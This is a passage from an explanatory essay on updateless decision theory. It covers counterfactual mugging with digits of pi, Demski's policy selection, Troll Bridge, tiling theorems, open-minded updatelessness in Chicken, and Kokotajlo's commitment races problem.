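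One would expect such trades to lead to the golden rule, which tells people to treat others as they would like to be treated. owencb doesn't claim that the rule came from these trades. But the idea could also explain why people feel more obliged to those near them. People can easily imagine swapping places with someone in their own community, and can easily believe that the other person would imagine it too. The more remote the other person's life is, the less confident they can be that the trade will work. This resembles Nesov's point that partners with a recent shared history are easier to find.

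One commenter asked what it could mean for a white slaveowner in the early nineteenth-century United States to swap places with a slave. Society assigned those positions so that reversing them would make both into utterly different people. owencb agreed that the idea was underspecified in such cases and that people would therefore trade less. But it would be enough to imagine a situation in which the slave had some kind of power over the owner, even if the reversal weren't exact. This protects the slave only weakly, since an owner who can't imagine such a situation has no reason to help.

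If people traded with more and more counterfactual partners, their aims might converge on an average of everyone's interests. owencb compares this to the agreement people would reach behind a veil of ignorance, but notes that the average would give less weight to those who can't or won't trade and more to those with power. Dai's compromise would be the extreme case, which people would approach by adding partners instead of starting from a point before anyone existed.

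Daniel Kokotajlo, another forum user, doubted that humans could do this. He asked whether acausal trade, like all trade, depends on enforcement. Two AIs might simulate each other and see that each had modified itself to uphold the agreement, but he didn't think a human could do the same. He also thought that if the partner exists in another universe, this is just ordinary acausal trade. owencb had suggested another motive: acting as if one were trading with an imagined partner may be a manageable rule that tends to produce good results.

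Enforcement is easier when the parties eventually meet. Armstrong (2019), in *"Fully" acausal trade*, distinguishes a copy in the next room, whom you will interact with after you both choose, from a copy in the next universe, whom you will never interact with. A counterfactual neighbour is like the copy in the next universe, but a real neighbour can return a favour, hold a grudge or tell others what you did. Parents and teachers also train children to follow the golden rule and make them feel guilty when they break it. Where that works, people follow the rule because someone bound them to it early on, and we can explain their behaviour without a counterfactual partner.

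## What if the ancestor knows less than its descendants?

A common ancestor can easily plan for a coin toss whose result only her descendants will learn. She doesn't know how the coin will land, but she can list both results and decide what her descendants should do in each case.

Suppose instead that the predictor in counterfactual mugging uses the trillionth digit of pi, with an even digit in place of heads and an odd one in place of tails. Nesov described a game of this kind, using the 10,000th digit, in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*. The woman's earlier self can't calculate the digit and gives each answer a probability of one half, so by her prior a policy of paying is worth $450, just as it was with the coin. By the time the predictor asks for the money, she has a computer that can check. (The predictor must not have picked a digit it already knew to be even. It could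 ask her for a random number before she hears about the game, and use that digit.)

A coin could have landed the other way, but if a digit of pi is even, a world where it is odd is as impossible as one where 2 + 2 = 5. The forum post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* draws the awkward conclusion that an agent that bets on digits of pi as it would on coins, and never wants to revise its plans, seems to need a fixed "logical prior". It would keep paying even after the digit had become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

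A commenter replied that the game is not well defined if the woman verifies the digit herself. If the predictor only tells her that the digit is even, there is a fact about how she would respond, whether or not the message is true. But if she calculates the digit correctly, she can get only one answer, and it is unclear what the predictor should examine to learn what she would have done had she gotten the other.

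The ancestor can still plan for a single digit she doesn't know by writing "if it is even, pay" on her sheet. She can't do this for all the mathematics her descendants will learn, because it will include theorems she has never thought of and proofs she couldn't follow.

### Delegating to a stronger reasoner

In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017), Scott Garrabrant treats this as a problem of delegation. He observes that the models in which we can define updateless choice give the agent unlimited logical ability, so it has only observations left to learn. Such an agent is as capable at the start as it will ever be, and its later selves can follow the policy it picks without thinking. Once the later selves can learn mathematics too, they become better reasoners than the agent whose policy they follow. That agent can't store a table listing an act for every state of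 mathematical knowledge, so it has to choose a complicated program and let it run.

Garrabrant says that with a coin, the agent hands control to a simple policy it understands, but with mathematics, it hands control to a more powerful agent it does not understand. People who design an AI more capable than themselves are in the second position.

An ancestor that knows less than its descendants is like a sender whose envoy has to free prisoners under a ten-thousand-page legal code. She can write one instruction for a flooded road and another for a dry one, but for the code she can only send someone who will read it and act for her, and she can't check his reading. Garrabrant argues that if her wishes and his are never to conflict, a single centre of control has to govern both of them. It must be simple enough for her to follow today and must still direct the envoy after he has become an expert.

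### Letting a weak reasoner choose

Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes that the weak reasoner choose how the strong one will use what it learns. His method relies on a logical inductor, an algorithm that Garrabrant and others designed to give probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. It works like a betting market whose prices are the probabilities, and the prices become more sensible the longer it runs. An agent with running time n decides as follows:

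1. It runs the inductor for a much shorter time, f(n). If n is a million and f(n) is its base-2 logarithm, this is about 20 steps.
2. It uses these early probabilities to compare policies. Each policy is a program that takes the inductor's later probabilities as input and gives an act as output. The agent picks the policy p that maximizes E[U | policy = p], the utility it expects on learning that p is its policy. Occasionally it picks one at random, so that it also learns about policies it would not otherwise try.
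3. It runs the inductor for the full time, gives the results to the chosen policy, and does what the policy prescribes.

In the game with pi, the early reasoner doesn't know the digit and chooses to pay, so the later reasoner pays even though it has worked out the digit. This works whenever finding the digit takes more computation than the early reasoner has.

The method also handles a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is weaker than the agent. The agent can simulate the predictor to learn what is in the opaque box before choosing, and is then tempted to take both boxes. A predictor that expects this leaves the opaque box empty. But if the agent settles its policy early enough, the calculation is short and the predictor can follow all of it. The best policy is then to take only the opaque box, and the predictor fills it.

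A third success is XOR blackmail. A predictor sends a letter demanding money if exactly one of two things is true: a disaster will strike, or the recipient will pay. An updateful follower of EDT pays, because paying would mean no disaster. Suppose, with invented figures, that the disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening and costs $1 million, and that the letter demands $1,000. Someone who always pays gets the letter in the 99 per cent of cases without a disaster, and loses an extra $990 on average. Someone who always refuses gets it only when disaster strikes, and loses nothing extra. The early reasoner sees that neither policy affects the disaster, so it refuses.

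All of this depends on choosing f well. An early reasoner that runs too briefly has chaotic beliefs and may choose a foolish policy, while one that runs too long learns the digit and refuses to pay. Demski gives no principle for choosing a point in between. Richard Ngo suggested in the comments that a still earlier reasoner could decide how to use the early one. Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on the problem, replied that each added layer protects better against learning too much but also gives control to a more ignorant reasoner.

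One problem, called Troll Bridge, defeats the method however slowly f grows. The agent gets 5 for staying where it is, 10 for crossing a bridge safely, and 0 if a troll blows the bridge up. The troll does so only when the agent is making one of its random choices. If the agent could prove that crossing leads to 0, it would cross only by random choice, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. So the claim "crossing leads to 0" is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system that can prove that a claim is true if provable can also prove the claim itself. The agent therefore proves that crossing leads to 0 and stays where it is, although it could have crossed safely by choosing to. Demski had not checked the argument in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it in the comments.

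The method also locks in whatever policy the early reasoner picks. Demski wanted an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without conflicting with its earlier self, and he did not expect this method to lead to one. In a later post, *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, he called the method a compromise and suggested that updateless decision theory might be "wrong in spirit rather than only in detail".

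Soto's variant binds the large reasoner less tightly by letting the small one learn too, though much more slowly. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes a case where this matters. A predictor returns every week to ask the woman for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, the predictor would have brought her $10,000 for every week in which she would have paid. By her prior, paying is worth an average of $4,950 a week, so if she is fully updateless she pays for the rest of her life. Demski expects many people to feel foolish by the hundredth week, and more so if the predictor uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

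Under Soto's scheme, the woman would pay for a long time and then stop. Judged by the prior, stopping is a loss, because a predictor that foresees when she will stop would bring no more money after that week in the other branch. But it limits how long she can go on acting on a bad early judgement. Soto thinks any problem this approach can't solve is unsolvable in principle.

### Learning without losing one's partners

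His reason is a trade-off he describes in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. Knowing more, including more mathematics, usually helps an agent get what it wants. But if the agent lets its actions depend on the digit, the self who finds it even and the self who would have found it odd each care only about their own branch, and they stop cooperating. The agent faces the same choice about every fact, and it often can't tell whether a fact is safe to act on until it knows a good deal about it.

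Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the choice by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision would depend on everything the agent had learned and the cooperation would already be lost. If the decision didn't depend on the new facts, the agent would be updateless about them.

Yudkowsky argues that information doesn't harm an updateless agent, because the agent reacts to it as its past self would have wanted and so stays coordinated with its counterfactual selves. The only exception he makes is for another agent that perversely punishes it for having learned something, and he thinks the punisher would lose by doing so. Soto agrees that an updateless agent can look at whatever it likes, but says there is a trade-off in how much its actions should depend on what it finds.

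Yudkowsky's reply assumes that the past self had a sensible reaction in mind, or at least that there is a fact about what its reaction would have been. This holds for a coin toss, but there may be no such fact for a theorem the past self had never formulated. A past self with confused beliefs may also have wanted something silly. Demski imagines an agent whose prior gave it an even chance of ending up in Lizard World, where the inhabitants richly reward anyone whose policy elsewhere is updateful. On Earth, this agent keeps refusing to pay predictors, even after it has excellent evidence that it is not in Lizard World. The information did the agent no harm as measured by its prior, but that prior was a bad standard.

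A commenter on Soto's post proposed the simpler rule of updating on calculations but not on observations. An agent following this rule would pay in the coin game, refuse in the game with pi, and never have a reason to avoid thinking. The commenter doubted that games like the one with pi are common enough to matter. Soto objected that philosophers such as Quine deny that there is a sharp line between logical truths and truths about the world. He was more worried that other agents might not follow the rule and might profit by committing before doing the calculations.

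The rule also has a drawback among real descendants. Suppose only one of the two envoys will have a chance to help, and the digit determines which. The sender would tell both to help, just as she would if it depended on a coin flip. But if the northern envoy cares only about his own mission, he refuses once he has calculated that he is the one who can help.

### When would an agent keep its decision procedure?

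An agent that chooses updatelessly is supposed never to want to change how it chooses. In 2024, Demski said he knew of no proof of this. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some proofs. In that paper, an earlier agent trusts a later one if it would not prefer to modify the later one when given the chance. A procedure "tiles" if an agent that uses it trusts its later selves to keep using it.

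The first theorem of Demski and colleagues concerns UDT 1.1, which chooses a complete policy at once. It assumes that payoffs depend only on the agent's outward behavior. For any policy in which a robot rewires its own circuits, there is another in which it only pretends to, and then behaves exactly as the rewired robot would have. Both policies have the same value, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the ancestor fixes every act in a single calculation, and no earlier self has to trust a later one. They want results that hold even when the earlier agent can't predict what the later one will do.

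Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, chooses one act at a time, which allows for such ignorance but means it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button, then forgets its choice, is told that this is the second round, and presses again. Pressing green both times pays $10, pressing red both times pays $5, and anything else pays nothing. If the agent thinks there is less than a one-third chance that it presses green in the other round, red has the higher expected payoff. The second theorem shows that UDT 1.0 would not choose to modify itself if such coordination failures never occur. The paper acknowledges that this assumes most of what it set out to explain.

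The third theorem replaces that assumption with several that describe how the agent reasons about itself:

- A self-modification changes one act in one other situation, and can't set off further modifications.
- Forcing a later act is worth exactly as much as finding that one would have done it anyway.
- The agent knows that its later acts will come from UDT 1.0, though not which acts they will be.
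- It is certain that the act it would choose in one situation, considered alone, is also part of the best pair of acts for two situations.
- When it thinks of a later act only as "whichever is best", it expects at least as much from that act as it would if it knew which one it was.

On these assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent trusts its later selves because it knows how they choose, which is the kind of trust an ignorant ancestor needs. But the last assumption is very demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. An ancestor whose descendants choose better than she does may reasonably expect good choices, but she usually can't put an exact value on them.

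The paper also considers how an ancestor might avoid tying her descendants to a poor prior. A predictor tosses a biased coin, whose bias is equally likely to take any value. It asks the woman for $10 if the coin lands heads, and may pay her $100 if it lands tails. Before this toss, it shows her several practice tosses. In one version, the predictor considers only what she would do after seeing those particular results. She should then use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. In the other version, her chance of the prize on tails is the probability that she would pay, averaged over all the practice results she might have seen. She should then pay regardless of which results she saw.

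In the first version, as with Dai's urn, the updateless agent acts as if it had learned from the evidence. Demski and colleagues want it to act as if it had learned from further thinking too, so that a bad early belief would matter only where something in another branch depends on it. They don't yet know how to do this. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, and it is hard to say what counts as an observation when an agent has only thought for longer. If the observation is the full list of the agent's later beliefs, the list is far too long for the early reasoner to have assigned it a probability. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that avoids the length problem, but the rest of the programme is conjecture.

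### A possibility nobody had thought of

An ancestor may also never have thought of something that matters, and so have no probability for it. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) studies this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare. The table shows what one driver gets. The payoffs follow the paper's, except that the figure for both swerving is invented.

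| | Other driver swerves | Other driver dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | −0.25 | −1 |
| **Dare** | 0 | −10 |

Alice plays against a predictor that moves first and knows how she will respond. If her policy is to swerve when the predictor dares, it dares and she gets −1. If her policy is to dare whatever it does, it swerves and she gets 0, so she adopts that policy. The predictor dares anyway, and she considers for the first time that some predictors might be crazy and dare no matter what.

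If Alice is closed-minded, she ignores the new idea, keeps to her plan and crashes. If she is open-minded, she works out what prior she should have started with, had she thought of crazy predictors, and switches to the best policy under that prior. Let c be the probability that this prior gives to meeting a crazy predictor. A policy of daring is worth −10c and a policy of swerving when the predictor dares is worth −1, so she swerves if c is above one tenth.

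She is still updateless, because she doesn't use what she has just seen as evidence about which kind of predictor she faces. A normal predictor would have swerved against her original policy. But if she decides that c should have been 5 per cent, she dares and crashes, because a 1 in 20 chance of −10 was better ex ante than a certain −1. She follows the policy her earlier self would have chosen with one more idea, so the ancestor is partly hypothetical.

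A normal predictor can exploit this by daring when it foresees that daring will make Alice consider crazy predictors and swerve. She then gets −1, where a closed-minded driver would have got 0. Macé and colleagues consider a rule that has her ignore a new idea whenever acting on it would let someone exploit her this way. But if c should have been one half, keeping to her original policy gets her −5 on average, compared with −1 for swerving. They show that no rule can always be both best by the revised prior and safe from such exploitation, and they would rather accept occasional exploitation.

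It is harder to say what c should be. Some philosophers propose that when a new possibility comes to mind, the ratios between one's old probabilities should stay the same. Others object that the new possibility may bear on how likely the old ones are. The proposal also doesn't determine how probable the new possibility is. One of the originators of open-minded updatelessness adds, in a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, that an agent could revise its prior after reflecting on how to set priors in general.

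Demski defends such revisions against an imaginary critic who says an agent has no choice but to trust its own prior. He asks the critic to imagine designers who want to give a powerful AI the prior that humans hold. They have narrowed it down to two candidates but can't tell which is right, and averaging the two would lead to disaster by the standards of one of them. The critic agrees that the AI should find out which candidate is correct and use that. Demski thinks people are in the same position, since they are still working out which prior they endorse. The argument is good for anyone unsure which prior they endorse, but it requires some standard for a correct prior, which he leaves open.

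### Racing to commit

Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes a danger that arises when both players of Chicken can commit themselves and each can learn about the other. He is concerned with agents who consider only the future consequences of their choices, not how those consequences came about. Such an agent swerves for a driver who has thrown his steering wheel out of the window, even if he did it to make her swerve. Whoever commits first therefore wins, though "first" doesn't necessarily mean earlier in time. An agent can lose if it works out that the other has committed before it makes its own commitment, so two agents can race merely by thinking about each other.

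Suppose a driver assigns probability r to the other having already committed to daring, and expects both to swerve if neither has committed by the time they meet. Committing is worth −10r on average and waiting is worth −r − 0.25(1 − r), so committing is better if r is below about 2.7 per cent. If both drivers put r below that, both commit and each gets −10. Thinking longer might have warned them, but a driver who kept thinking might also have found that the other had committed, and would then have had to swerve.

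Commitments made with too little knowledge may cause harm even when they are well-intentioned. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve, after only a little thought, to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution allows as bullying, while the other judges fairness by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, each finds the other's demand outrageous, and their resolutions commit them to war. *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* describes a milder version of the problem. Two parties who build an AI together can decide now how much weight it gives each party's preferences, when they know too little to get this right, or they can let the AI decide once it knows more.

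One objection is that capable agents would see the crash coming. Kokotajlo replies that they feel the pressure to commit while still ignorant, and that waiting helps them collectively but hurts each one individually. He is not certain that the problem is serious. Yudkowsky expects very intelligent agents to find a way to coordinate. Soto doubts that intelligence is enough, because agents that get better at cooperating also get better at tricking each other. He compares the task to beating a copy of oneself at Go, which doesn't get easier as one improves.

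Descendants of one ancestor need not race each other to commit. If she cares about both equally, she can compare their combined payoffs before the split. The total is −0.5 if both swerve, −1 if one swerves and the other dares, and −20 if both dare. She tells both to swerve, and if she can bind them, neither can make a rival commitment first. Even if she never considered the matter, two descendants who reason the same way from the same prior may avoid the crash, because neither can commit in the hope that the other is too cautious to do the same. Under EDT or FDT, each compares its payoff of −10 if both commit with −0.25 if both hold back.

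This works only while the descendants rely on what they share. If they are updateful and care only about their own missions, they may race each other as strangers would. Open-minded descendants can also diverge, because one may think of a possibility that never occurs to the other and revise its prior alone.

A shared policy doesn't protect the descendants from conflict with outsiders either. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, warns that AIs that can make credible commitments, for example by locking in how their successors will act, could bind themselves to incompatible demands. An ancestor who binds her descendants early can stop them from racing each other, but she may also commit them all to a fight with the descendants of an ancestor she doesn't know about.
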